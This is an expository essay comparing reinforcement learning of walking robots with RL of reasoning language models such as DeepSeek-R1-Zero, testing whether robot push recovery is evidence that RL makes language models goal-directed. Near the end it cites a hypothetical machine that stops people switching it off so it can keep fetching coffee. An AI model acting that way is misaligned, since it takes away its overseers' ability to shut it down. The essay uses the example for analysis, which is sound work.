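# Disanalogies between legged locomotion control and reinforcement learning of language models

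## How a walking robot and a reasoning model are trained

Legged locomotion control is the branch of robotics that makes machines walk. A controller reads the robot's sensors many times a second and sends position commands to the joints, so that the robot goes where its operator wants without falling. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024) begins its history in the 1980s, when simple feedback rules could keep machines with one, two and four legs moving dynamically. Later controllers mostly computed their motions from a physical model of the robot. Even in Learning Locomotion, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA that ended in 2009, learned components were only a small part of the software. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) calls reinforcement learning the standard approach today. Engineers train a neural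 network by trial and error in thousands of simulated copies of the robot, then load it onto the real machine.

Developers of large language models also use reinforcement learning. They first pretrain a network to predict text, then reward it for some outputs and not others. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes a shift from rewarding answers that people prefer towards training models, known as agentic language models, to work through a task over many steps with tools.

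Walking robots and language models are trained with some of the same reinforcement learning algorithms. A trained robot can regain its balance after a shove, and some people take this as evidence that reinforcement learning produces goal-directed behaviour in general, including in language models. The strength of that evidence depends on what the two kinds of training have in common, so this section compares one real training run of each.

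### Policies, rewards and advantages

A policy is the trained function that maps what a system observes to its next action, or to probabilities over actions. For example, suppose a toy robot has three strides to make, and its policy makes each one short or long with equal probability. A short stride never topples the robot, but a long one does half of the time, and a fall ends the attempt. Every stride that leaves the robot standing earns a reward of 1.

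One attempt, with everything observed and done in it, is a trajectory. Its return is the sum of its rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (at most 1) for every step it lies in the future:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, three successful strides give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while a fall on the second stride gives a return of 1. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the coin-flipping policy's return is about 1.60.

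The advantage measures how much better an action or a trajectory did than expected. A robot that opens with a short stride can expect 2.13 in all, so the short stride has an advantage of +0.53. Opening with a long stride lowers the expectation to 1.07, an advantage of −0.53. Training then makes actions with positive advantages more probable and actions with negative advantages less so. In REINFORCE, one of the earliest algorithms of this family, Zhang and colleagues give the direction of the update as the average of

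(R − b) ∇ log π(a|s)

over sampled trajectories. R is the reward obtained and b a baseline, usually the expected reward, so that R − b estimates the advantage. The gradient term is the change to the network's weights that would make action a more likely in situation s.

In practice the algorithm has to estimate the true expectations from samples. A long stride can happen to end well on one attempt even though long strides are worse on average. It takes many attempts to see this, which is one reason both of the runs below use large batches.

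Suppose an update raises the probability of a short stride to 0.6, which raises the expected return to 1.79. The old trajectories no longer reflect the policy's behavior or its expected return, so on-policy training discards them and collects new ones with the current policy. Ha and colleagues report that on-policy algorithms have been the most common choice for legged robots. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes much the same loop for language models, in which the policy generates responses to prompts, a reward model scores them, and an optimizer uses the scores to adjust the weights.

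### The ANYmal run

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) trained a policy for ANYmal C, a four-legged robot made by ANYbotics. The method is five years old, but it is a useful example because they published the reward weights, the algorithm's settings and the code, so readers can follow the whole run with numbers.

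The policy acts 50 times a second. Its observation contains the velocity and rotation of the robot's body, the direction of gravity, the position and speed of every joint, the policy's own previous action, the commanded velocity, and 108 measurements of the height of the ground nearby. Its action is a set of 12 target positions, one for each joint. A conventional controller at the motors converts the difference between target and actual position into torque. The simulator advances the physics by four steps of 5 milliseconds before the policy acts again.

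After each action, the simulator computes a reward as a weighted sum of nine terms, which mainly reward following the commanded velocity and penalize undesirable motion. A reward given at every or nearly every step is called a dense reward. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds, or 1,000 actions, and ends early if the robot's body touches the ground. The discount factor is 0.99, which puts most of the weight on rewards in roughly the next two seconds.

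The algorithm is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), and two of its parts matter for the comparison with language models. One is the critic, a second network that learns to predict the discounted sum of future rewards from the current situation. Writing V for its prediction, PPO computes after each step the surprise

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

which is the reward just received plus the new forecast, less the old forecast. In the toy example a first stride that succeeds gives 1 + 0.9 × 1.26 − 1.60, or about +0.53, and one that ends in a fall gives −1.60. The advantage of an action is its own surprise plus a fading share of the surprises that follow:

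Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

Rudin and colleagues set λ, which controls the fading, to 0.95. The method needs several consecutive time steps from each robot, and learning went poorly with fewer than about 25, or half a second of walking.

PPO's other important part is a limit on how far one batch of data can move the policy. The algorithm takes the ratio between an action's probability under the new policy and under the policy that collected the data, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond 1 ± ε. With ε = 0.2, as in this run, an action of probability 0.5 with a positive advantage gains nothing further in the objective once its probability reaches 0.6. (Joint positions vary continuously, so on the robot the ratio compares probability densities.)

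For each update, 4,096 simulated robots take 24 steps, producing 98,304 actions, each with a reward. PPO passes over this batch five times, in four chunks each time, taking 20 gradient steps before it collects new data. An update covers less than half a second of each robot's walk, and a full episode spans about 42 updates. When the 20-second limit cuts off an episode, the training code adds the critic's forecast of future reward to the last reward, since the robot could have gone on walking. Rudin and colleagues found that this correction raised the total reward by roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

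After 1,500 updates the policy had learned from about 147 million rewarded steps, equivalent to 12 minutes of simulated walking for each robot and 34 days for all of them combined. Training took under 20 minutes on one workstation graphics card. The robots started on easy ground and moved to harder ground as they improved, with varied friction and occasional shoves. In simulation the finished policy almost always climbed steps of up to 20 centimetres. The physical robot had an imperfect map of the terrain, and Rudin and colleagues capped its commanded speed at 0.6 metres per second. It could still walk up and down stairs.

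Work from 2026 still uses much of this setup, though other methods now rival PPO. *Morphology-Conditioned World Model for Cross-Embodiment Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) describes training on eight kinds of quadruped, including ANYmal C, again with 4,096 parallel simulations, target joint positions as actions and a velocity-tracking reward with penalties. But this system learns a model of how the robots move and trains the policy on trajectories that the model predicts. A PPO policy given the same description of each robot's body reached the same performance on the training robots, but it needed about twice as many simulated steps to begin converging and did worse on robots outside the training set.

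Bohlinger and Peters depart further from the 2021 recipe. Their humanoids still receive position targets for 12 leg joints 50 times a second and a reward at every step. But the reward uses only accelerations and rotations that an onboard sensor can measure, and the algorithm is off-policy, so it stores old experience and keeps learning from it. A single simulated robot learned to walk after 12 to 14 minutes of experience. These results come only from simulation, with a noise-free sensor.

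### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to solve problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) documents the training. The starting policy was DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to this model, without the usual intermediate stage of training it to imitate worked examples.

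Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe text generation in reinforcement learning terms. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next observation is that text with the new token added, so nothing about the transition is uncertain once the token is chosen. A trajectory is one complete response. Zhang and colleagues use a coarser description, in which the whole response is one action and the episode lasts one step. Both descriptions fit the same training, but any count of "steps" depends on which one is used.

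The model had to write its reasoning and then its final answer, each between designated markers. Simple rules scored the response. For a mathematical problem, a program compared the final answer with a reference answer and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, software ran the code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, checked that the reasoning was between its markers, but the rules did not score the quality of the reasoning. Apart from the format check, this is an outcome reward, which depends only on the result of the trajectory. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to score these tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

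A critic like the one in PPO would have to predict, from a half-written response, whether the final answer will be correct. *DeepSeek-R1* gives two reasons for not using one. The critic is usually about as large as the policy, so it requires a lot of extra memory and computation. The model may also revise or contradict the beginning of a long response later on, so the beginning doesn't reliably predict whether the final answer will be correct.

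DeepSeek instead used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For every question the policy writes a group of 16 responses, and the average score of the group takes the critic's place. The advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆),

its distance from the group's mean, measured in standard deviations.

Suppose that all 16 responses to a geometry problem follow the format and four of them reach the correct answer. The format reward is the same for all 16, so it cancels out. The mean accuracy reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. Training applies each response's advantage to all of its tokens, making the four correct responses more probable and the other twelve less probable. If only one response were correct, its advantage would be +3.87, so a rare success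 on a hard question changes the policy more than a common success on an easier one. If all 16 responses are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question.

GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the probability ratio and adds a penalty for drifting away from a reference copy of the policy. DeepSeek gave the penalty a small weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest policy every 400 steps. The limit on the ratio can be far looser than on the robot. For DeepSeek-R1, the follow-up model, the company set ε to 10, while Rudin and colleagues used 0.2. DeepSeek warned that low values cut off the learning signal for many tokens.

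GRPO does not need a critic, but PPO, which uses one, can also work on language. In a comparison on mathematical problems with a smaller model, DeepSeek found that PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the value Rudin and colleagues used for walking, but came close to GRPO at λ = 1.

Each training step used 512 responses, 16 for each of 32 questions. The 10,400 steps used about 5.3 million responses, each scored at its end. DeepSeek generated 8,192 responses at a time and split them across 16 successive steps, so the last step trained on responses from a slightly older policy. The run was therefore only loosely on-policy, like the ANYmal run, in which 20 gradient steps share a batch.

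The number of distinct questions is less clear. DeepSeek reports 1.6 passes through the data, which would imply about 208,000 questions, but the reasoning questions listed in *DeepSeek-R1* total 88,000.

The model's responses were limited to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and to 65,536 after that, but most were shorter. DeepSeek describes reasoning of hundreds to thousands of tokens, growing steadily over the run. Both length and accuracy jumped when the limit doubled. As a rough guide to scale, the mathematical examples that DeepSeek collected for supervised training in the later DeepSeek-R1 pipeline averaged about 6,100 tokens. Most of those examples were filtered model responses.

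On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

### Adding tools to the trajectory

DeepSeek-R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, and neither it nor R1-Zero is an agentic language model in the sense used above. Agentic training makes the trajectory longer and adds interaction with an outside world. A model asked which of two towns had more rain last year might reason for a few sentences and then write a search query between special markers. Software detects the markers, runs the search and inserts the results into the text. The model reads them, perhaps searches again, and then answers.

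In the formal account of Zhang and colleagues, the actions are now ordinary text and tool calls, and the results of the calls are observations. The policy does not generate the text of a search result, so the update applies only to the tokens it did generate. The next observation is also no longer certain, since a web page may be missing or a program may crash. A tool call can also change things outside the text, for example by editing a file. The reward may still arrive only when the task is complete, or the designers may add smaller rewards for progress along the way.

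### The two runs side by side

Totals in the table follow by arithmetic from the published settings.

| | ANYmal, 2021 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Untrained network | Pretrained model with 671 billion parameters |
| Observation | Body and joint measurements, commanded velocity, 108 ground heights | The question and the text written so far |
| Action | 12 target joint positions, 50 times a second | One token |
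| Longest trajectory | 1,000 actions (20 seconds) | 32,768 tokens, later 65,536 |
| Reward | Weighted sum of nine terms after every action | Correctness and format, once at the end |
| Discount factor | 0.99 | None in the formula, equivalent to γ = 1 |
| Algorithm | PPO | GRPO |
| Expected result, for the advantage | Forecast by a learned critic | Mean score of 16 responses to the same question |
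| Data per update | 4,096 robots × 24 actions = 98,304 actions | 32 questions × 16 responses = 512 responses |
| Updates | 1,500, of 20 gradient steps each | 10,400, of one gradient step each |
| Total experience | About 147 million rewarded actions | About 5.3 million scored responses |

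## The argument from push recovery to goal-directed language models

When someone shoves a walking robot and it staggers, catches itself and walks on, it is natural to describe the robot as trying to stay up. Getting from there to a claim about language models takes four premises:

1. On-policy training exposes a policy to the situations that its own errors lead to.
2. Reward in those situations favours policies that get back on course.
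3. Getting back on course after many different disturbances is goal-directedness, or part of it.
4. Reinforcement learning of language models shares whatever does the work in premises 1 and 2.

If all four hold, reinforcement learning makes language models more goal-directed than pretraining does.

This argument is reconstructed from pieces published in separate literatures, and nobody seems to have published the whole argument in one place. The nearest thing is Understanding AI's *Reinforcement learning, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* (2025), a newsletter article on how language models became able to carry out long tasks. It traces the failures of early language-model agents to small mistakes that compounded, and credits reinforcement learning with letting later models learn from their own mistakes. That covers premise 1 and much of premise 4, but the article is about reliability,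 and its argument doesn't involve goals or pushed robots.

A commenter on a post by the pseudonymous writer gwern separately reaches the same conclusion, arguing that a model trained to predict a fixed body of text is less goal-directed than one trained by reinforcement on its own samples. The commenter considers the text predictor still somewhat goal-directed, because predicting what a goal-directed agent will do requires simulating one.

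### Errors that compound

Premise 1 comes from research on imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's actions. Around 2009 Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded himself playing the racing game SuperTuxKart and trained a neural network to press the buttons he would have pressed. According to Understanding AI, the network drove properly for a few seconds, then drifted to the side of the track and fell off. Ross was a good player and seldom went near the edge, so his recordings contained little about what to do there. A small mistake could therefore put the network in a situation its training data barely covered, where it made more mistakes.

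Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a trajectory, and let every step have a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner picks a different action from the expert's, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Then the learner's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most

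T²ε.

In a walk as long as a full ANYmal episode (T = 1,000), a learner that errs once in 10,000 actions would make 0.1 errors on average if it stayed in the expert's situations. The bound allows an extra loss of 1,000² × 0.0001 = 100, equivalent to 100 completely failed steps.

The square appears because a longer walk gives the learner more chances to make an error and leaves more steps for each error to spoil. Suppose the learner never recovers from its first error and loses every step from then on. It can expect to lose about 48 of 1,000 steps and about 187 of 2,000, so doubling the walk nearly quadruples the loss. If it errs just as often but recovers within ten steps, it loses about one step in the shorter walk and two in the longer.

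The quadratic bound describes a worst case, but some problems do behave this way. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point to an example by Kääriäinen that happens to resemble language modelling. A learner predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. During training the previous item is always correct, and afterwards it is whatever the learner itself produced. The expected number of mistakes is

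T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2,

which for T = 1,000 and ε = 0.0001 comes to about 47. The formula fits a sequence in which one error makes every later item wrong until a second error happens to make them right again. Pretraining has the same mismatch. The model learns to continue text that people wrote, and then has to continue its own.

The remedy that Ross and colleagues propose, called DAgger, is to let the learner act and ask the expert what it should have done in each situation it reached. The algorithm adds these answers to the training data, retrains the policy and repeats. In the kart game, the network drove while Ross pressed the buttons he would have pressed in its place, and after a few laps of this it could stay on the track. If a policy errs with probability ε in the situations that it visits itself, its extra cost is at most

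uTε,

where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. With u = 10, the bound is 1 for the walk of 1,000 steps and 2 for the walk of 2,000.

If the expert can undo a mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows linearly with T, but if the mistake is irreversible, u can be as large as T and the bound is quadratic again. Training on the situations the learner itself reaches therefore helps only with errors that can be undone.

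Reinforcement learning also lacks the expert that, in DAgger, supplies the right action at the edge of the track. Under PPO and GRPO, the policy gets only a reward and has to find the right action by trial and error, so the linear bound is not a theorem about either algorithm. The error rate ε also does not transfer neatly to language, because a token can differ from the one a human writer chose and be just as good. However, the diagnosis that a policy needs practice in the situations its own errors produce does carry over, and it is enough to support premise 1.

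### How simulated humanoids learned to recover from pushes

A standing person can usually absorb a light push by turning the ankles. After a harder push, the person also swings the upper body at the hips to counteract the fall, or the feet tip onto their edges. If none of this is enough, the person takes a step. Robotics engineers traditionally wrote separate controllers for these strategies and rules for switching between them. Two studies instead trained a single policy to use all of these strategies.

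Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids*, used a simulation of NASA's Valkyrie, a humanoid of 137 kilograms. The policy set 11 joint angles 25 times a second. Every five seconds during training, the simulator pushed the robot's pelvis horizontally in a random direction. To choose the strength of the pushes, the researchers used a standard formula for the largest impulse that a robot can absorb without stepping:

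J = m √(g/z) d.

Here m is the robot's mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, z the height of its centre of mass, and d the horizontal distance from the centre of mass to the edge of the area under its feet. For a push from the front or back, this gives 137 × √(9.81/1.1) × 0.13, or about 53 newton-seconds. The training pushes ranged from half to twice this value.

All four strategies appeared. The policy absorbed a push of 72 newton-seconds without stepping. After a push of 240 newton-seconds, more than double the hardest in training, it took eight steps and then stood still. It also recovered from pushes of 120 newton-seconds to the upper torso and 108 to the thigh or shin, although training had included no pushes to those parts of the body. It could land on its feet after a drop of 55 centimetres.

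*On the Emergence of Whole-body Strategies from Humanoid Robot Push-recovery Learning* (Ferigo, Camoriano and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with a simulated iCub, a 33-kilogram humanoid, in which the policy also controlled the arms. About every five seconds, the simulator applied a force of 200 newtons for 0.2 seconds in a random direction. The policy developed ankle, hip and stepping strategies, and also swung the robot's arms and torso to cancel the momentum of a push. The robot stayed upright under horizontal forces of up to 300 newtons from every direction, and up to 400 from some. When random 200-newton pushes came every three seconds on average, it withstood a mean of 17 in a row at the base of the torso, where pushes were applied in training, compared with 10 at the elbow and 5 at the chest.

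These are strong results for premise 2, but the word "emergence" in the title needs some care. The designers supplied a good deal more than a penalty for falling over. Yang and colleagues rewarded an upright torso, a centre of mass above the middle of the feet, and equal weight on both feet, and they penalized energy use. The reward even specified how fast the body should move, using the capture point, which is the spot where the robot has to put its foot to come to rest:

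x + v √(z/g),

with x the position of the centre of mass and v its velocity. At half a metre per second, Valkyrie's capture point lies 17 centimetres ahead of its centre of mass. Its toes reach 13 centimetres ahead, so it has to step. The policy had to discover how to coordinate its joints, but the reward already contained a piece of balance theory.

The choice of strategy also depended closely on the reward. Valkyrie's policy never learned to jump sideways to escape a push from the side, because it earned less reward when the centre of mass moved fast. In early runs by Ferigo and colleagues, the robot tipped onto the edges of its feet. The Valkyrie researchers had counted this as a recovery strategy, but Ferigo and colleagues considered it a fault and added a reward for keeping the soles parallel to the ground. They list the effort of designing such a reward among the limitations of their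 method.

The two studies complicate premise 1 as well. Much of the robots' practice in recovering came from shoves that the engineers added so that the policy would explore more situations than its own stumbling would have led to. The iCub policy also began every episode with its joints displaced and moving. And the mechanism doesn't require on-policy training. Yang and colleagues tried three algorithms, one of which, DDPG, is off-policy, and all four strategies appeared with each of them. In all three, the learner's own behaviour generated the data. Premise 1 is safest if it claims only this, with on-policy training as the most direct case.

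Neither policy had run on a physical robot. The Valkyrie simulation enforced the real machine's joint limits, which makes its movements plausible. The iCub policy tended to make small hops rather than full steps, which its designers attributed to stiff low-level controllers and inaccurate modelling of contact with the ground. The reliance on simulation matters little for premise 2, since a simulated reward can favour recovery whether or not the skill transfers to hardware.

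### Two senses of goal-directedness

Premise 3 is the philosophical one, and it is easy to accept it in one sense of "goal-directed" and then use it in another. A system is goal-directed in the behavioural sense if it reaches the same end by varied means, from many starting points and after many disturbances. It is goal-directed in the representational sense if it chooses its actions using an internal representation of the end and of the actions' consequences.

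Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, gave an early and influential account of the behavioural kind. They deliberately ignored what is inside an object and considered only how the object and its surroundings affect each other. On their definition, behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed towards a final condition, in which the object stands in some definite relation to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo is therefore purposeful, but a clock isn't, because its orderly movement has no final condition. They held that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal governs what the object does next. A robot that senses its own tilt and corrects it meets this description, so on their account premise 3 is hardly controversial.

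Critics thought the account was too broad. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, observed that under the account's definition of behaviour, a still object "behaves" if the things around it move. He also paraphrased negative feedback as a process in which the effects of what an object does act back on the object and oppose what it is doing. Taken literally, that description covers a marble rolling about in a bowl.

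The passive walker is a more troublesome case than the marble because it walks. It is a pair of legs that strides down a gentle slope with no motor, sensor or controller. Gravity supplies the energy, and the shape and weight of the legs produce the gait. Suppose each stride halves any small deviation from the regular gait. If a nudge throws a leg off by four degrees, the error shrinks to two degrees after one stride, then one, then half a degree. An onlooker would see push recovery, even though nothing in the walker senses or actively corrects the error.

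Rosenblueth and colleagues can exclude the walker because they reserve purpose for objects that supply the energy for their own behaviour. But this rule also excludes a bird soaring on the wind, their own example of passive behaviour, which may well be steering towards something, so energy seems to be the wrong criterion. A better reason to exclude the walker is that it returns to its gait in only one way and over a narrow range of disturbances. A harder nudge knocks it over. It has at most a trace of goal-directedness in the behavioural sense and none in the representational sense.

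A thermostat comes closer to meeting the behavioural definition. It brings a room to 20 degrees from 10 or from 17, with the window open or shut. But it meets the definition only in part, because it can only switch the heating on and off. Its setting arguably represents the goal, but nothing inside it represents what the heating does to the room. If someone puts a hot lamp next to the sensor, the heating stays off and the room goes cold.

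The third test case comes from Yvain's blog post *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011). A robot rolls forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at whatever registers as blue. Anyone watching would say that its goal is to rid the world of blue objects. But when it meets a grey projector that produces a blue hologram, it shoots the hologram and ignores the projector, every time it passes. With a colour-inverting lens over its camera, it shoots yellow objects. Yvain concludes that the robot is a "behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". It has only a colour threshold and no representation of a goal, so it looks goal-directed in the behavioural sense while a laser can destroy the blue objects it meets, but not when the same goal requires different means.

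In the comments, Wei Dai imagined a second robot that models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that a shot will change a blue cell's colour, and prefers worlds with less blue. It chooses its actions using a representation of a goal, yet behaves exactly like the first robot. The essay *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* has a similar pair of tic-tac-toe players. One searches ahead for a winning line and the other looks up each move in a table, but they play identical games. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searcher adapts, while the player using the table keeps making its old moves. Behaviour can therefore separate the two senses only in new situations, and not always even then. For example, Wei Dai's robot has a goal but would go on shooting holograms because its model of the world is poor.

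*Focus* (adamShimi, 2020) argues that a system can have a goal and be bad at achieving it. If so, the force that a robot withstands is a poor measure of how goal-directed it is. A policy that falls at 300 newtons may be no less directed at staying upright than one that falls at 400. The post proposes instead to compare a system's policy with the policies that reinforcement learning would produce if the goal were the reward. This measure doesn't suit the present argument, because any policy trained by reinforcement learning would be close to such policies by construction, and the conclusion about language models would follow without any evidence from robots. Premise 3 needs a standard that doesn't mention the training method.

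One commenter on adamShimi's post, Gordon Seidoh Worley, objected that a full agent must also know what it is trying to do. adamShimi sided with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, for whom having a goal just means that treating the system as if it had one predicts its behaviour well. This is again the disagreement between the representational and behavioural senses, and the push-recovery studies can't resolve it.

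The push-recovery experiments show the humanoids meeting the behavioural definition of goal-directedness more fully than the thermostat, the walker or the blue-minimizing robot. The policies reached the same end by different strategies, depending on the push, and coped with some pushes unlike any in training. But older, hand-designed controllers can also recover from pushes. Yang and colleagues compared their learned policy with such controllers, dividing each push's impulse by the robot's mass. Without stepping, the learned policy withstood 0.57 newton-seconds per kilogram from the front or back, while two conventional controllers, also in simulation, withstood 0.52 and 0.6.

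The studies provide almost no evidence about whether the policies represent the outcomes of movements. The Valkyrie policy is a network with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 25 units that turns the current measurements directly into joint angles. It doesn't use the critic when choosing an action. The network might represent where a movement will lead, but the results don't require this, and even linear policies, which have no hidden layers, can produce walking.

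So premise 3 is sound in the behavioural sense, and the conclusion can apply only in that sense, which limits its use in arguments about AI risk. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a machine that prevents people from switching it off because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Expecting this means using the goal alone to predict behaviour in a situation unlike any in training. A shove to the shin instead of the pelvis is a much smaller departure from training. The humanoids could neither perceive where the pushes came from nor stop them, so the experiments could not show whether a policy would deal with the source of the pushes or, like the blue-minimizing robot, keep responding to their effects.

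### Carrying the argument over to language models

The robot studies make the phrase "whatever does the work" in premise 4 more specific. The learner's own behaviour generated the training data. The robots were often off balance because of their own errors or the shoves. Recovery was usually possible, and policies that recovered earned more reward than policies that didn't.

The first of these clearly holds for a run like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, in which the model learned from its own responses. If the third line of a proof contains a slip, that slip is part of the input for every later line. In pretraining, the model has to continue from a slip like this only when a human writer made a similar one. *Understanding AI* applies the same reasoning to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, arguing that the more tokens a model trained only by imitation generates, the more likely it is to go wrong.

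Language models can often recover from mistakes, too. A model can write that the third line is wrong and redo it, and a coding agent can read an error message and edit the file. In the imitation bound, u is small for such mistakes but large when an agent deletes the only copy of a file or sends an email to the wrong person.

The other two parts are less certain. R1-Zero's training included nothing like the shoves, so the model practised recovering only from its own mistakes. Its reward for correctness came only once, at the end. A response that recovers from a mistake gets more reward than one that doesn't, but no more than one that was right throughout, and the reward doesn't indicate which lines made the difference. Whether this favours recovery in the way premise 2 requires depends on details of the reward that didn't arise in the robot studies.

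The conclusion also compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, and the kart network makes pretraining look worse than it is. Ross's recordings had few examples of a driver returning from the edge of the track. Human text is full of corrections, in forum threads, revised proofs and debugging logs, so a language model has trained on many recoveries before reinforcement learning begins. These are recoveries from other people's errors, which may or may not resemble the model's own. Measuring how much reinforcement learning adds would require experiments on language models.

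### When a difference counts

Robots and language models differ in many ways, but a difference matters to this argument only if it changes a mechanism that one of the premises relies on. The robot ANYmal has legs and a battery, for example, but no premise depends on either.

Such a difference may also strengthen the inference, and trajectory length is an example. The quadratic bound T²ε exceeds the linear bound uTε by a factor of T/u. With u = 10, that factor is 100 for a walk of 1,000 actions. If each token counts as a step and mistakes are equally easy to undo, it is 610 for a response of 6,100 tokens, roughly the average among DeepSeek's mathematical examples. On these assumptions, practice in one's own errors helps the language model more than the robot, which strengthens premise 1. The lack of shoves weakens the inference, because it removes a source of practice that the robots had.

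One difference can also affect two premises in opposite directions, so the comparison has to be made premise by premise. A longer response supports premise 1 because it gives the model more of its own errors to learn from. But it weakens premise 2 because it spreads a single final reward over more tokens, which makes it harder for training to pick out the ones that led back on course.

If a difference between robots and language models refutes one of the argument's premises, then push recovery in robots is no evidence about language models on that point. The conclusion could still be true, because reinforcement learning could make language models goal-directed through some process not found in walking robots. The evidence for that would have to come from language models.

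## Step-by-step rewards and outcome rewards

According to premise 2, reward favours policies that get back on course. ANYmal received a reward 50 times a second, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero received a score only at the end of each response, so the premise could hold for the robot and fail for the language model.

Rewards differ in timing and in purpose, and the two are easy to confuse. A sparse reward, unlike a dense one, arrives rarely, perhaps only once. Some reward terms measure the result that the designers want, while guiding terms measure something that tends to lead to it. R1-Zero's score for a correct answer is sparse and measures the result. Valkyrie's reward for keeping equal weight on both feet was dense and guiding. ANYmal's reward for following the commanded speed is dense but measures the result, because the operator wants the robot to move at that speed.

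A guiding reward term can also be sparse. In *BeamDojo*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a humanoid to cross stepping stones and narrow beams. Whenever a foot touched the terrain, the simulator checked a set of points on its sole and subtracted reward for every point with no foothold beneath it. This penalty applies only while a foot is in contact, and it measures how the robot places its feet rather than whether it reaches the other side. Dense locomotion rewards might have outweighed it, so Wang and colleagues trained a separate critic for each kind of reward and put the two sets of advantages on a common scale before adding them.

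The timing of a reward affects how easily training can connect it with the action that earned it. A robot may be rewarded for a recovery itself or only for what the recovery makes possible, depending on the reward's purpose.

### ANYmal's nine terms

Rudin and colleagues published the complete formula for ANYmal's reward. The simulator multiplies the value on each line below by its weight, adds the results, and multiplies the total by the length of a time step, 0.02 seconds.

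| What the term measures | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Forward and sideways speed | φ(commanded − actual) | 1 |
| Turning speed | φ(commanded − actual) | 0.5 |
| Vertical speed | −(speed)² | 4 |
| Speed of rolling and pitching | −(speed)² | 0.05 |
| Joint motion | −(acceleration)² − (speed)² | 0.001 |
| Joint torques | −(torque)² | 0.00002 |
| Changes in the joint targets | −(rate of change)² | 0.25 |
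| Collisions of knees, shanks or feet | −(number of collisions) | 0.001 |
| Time each foot spends in the air | time − 0.5 seconds, added over the feet | 2 |

Where a quantity has several components, such as 12 joint torques, the formula adds up their squares. The function φ turns an error into a score between 0 and 1:

φ(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/0.25).

A perfect match scores 1, an error of half a metre per second scores 0.37, and an error of one metre per second scores 0.02.

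Only the two φ terms measure what the operator asked for. The penalties are meant to make the motion smoother and more natural, and the last term encourages longer steps, which Rudin and colleagues found better-looking.

Suppose ANYmal is walking exactly as commanded when a shove adds one metre per second of sideways speed, the largest sideways push in its training. The body also starts to roll at 2 radians per second and to bounce at 0.2 metres per second. The next table shows the first four terms as these errors shrink, and omits those for the joints, collisions and foot timing.

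| | Sideways error (m/s) | Roll (rad/s) | Bounce (m/s) | Reward before multiplying by 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shove | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Just after it | 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| Errors halved | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.78 |
| Errors halved again | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.26 |

The robot immediately loses nine tenths of this reward, then regains some of it each time its errors shrink. If the errors halve every tenth of a second, the robot loses about 0.18 in reward overall, as much as it earns in six steps of steady walking. If they halve every fifth of a second, it loses 0.35. Training can therefore favour the quicker recovery within a second or so of the shove, without waiting to see whether the robot completes its 20 seconds.

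The formula has no separate penalty for falling, but a fall ends the episode, so the robot loses all the reward it would have received afterwards. Steady walking receives 0.03 per step from these four terms, which adds up to 0.03/0.01 = 3 at a discount factor of 0.99. A fall therefore loses far more reward than a slow recovery, but even a policy that never falls gets more reward if it settles quickly.

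For ANYmal, premise 2 is nearly true by design. The reward is highest during steady walking at the commanded speed, and a shove moves the robot away from that. Push recovery shows that reinforcement learning can learn to return to a condition that the reward defines at every step, which is a real achievement but a limited test of anything more general.

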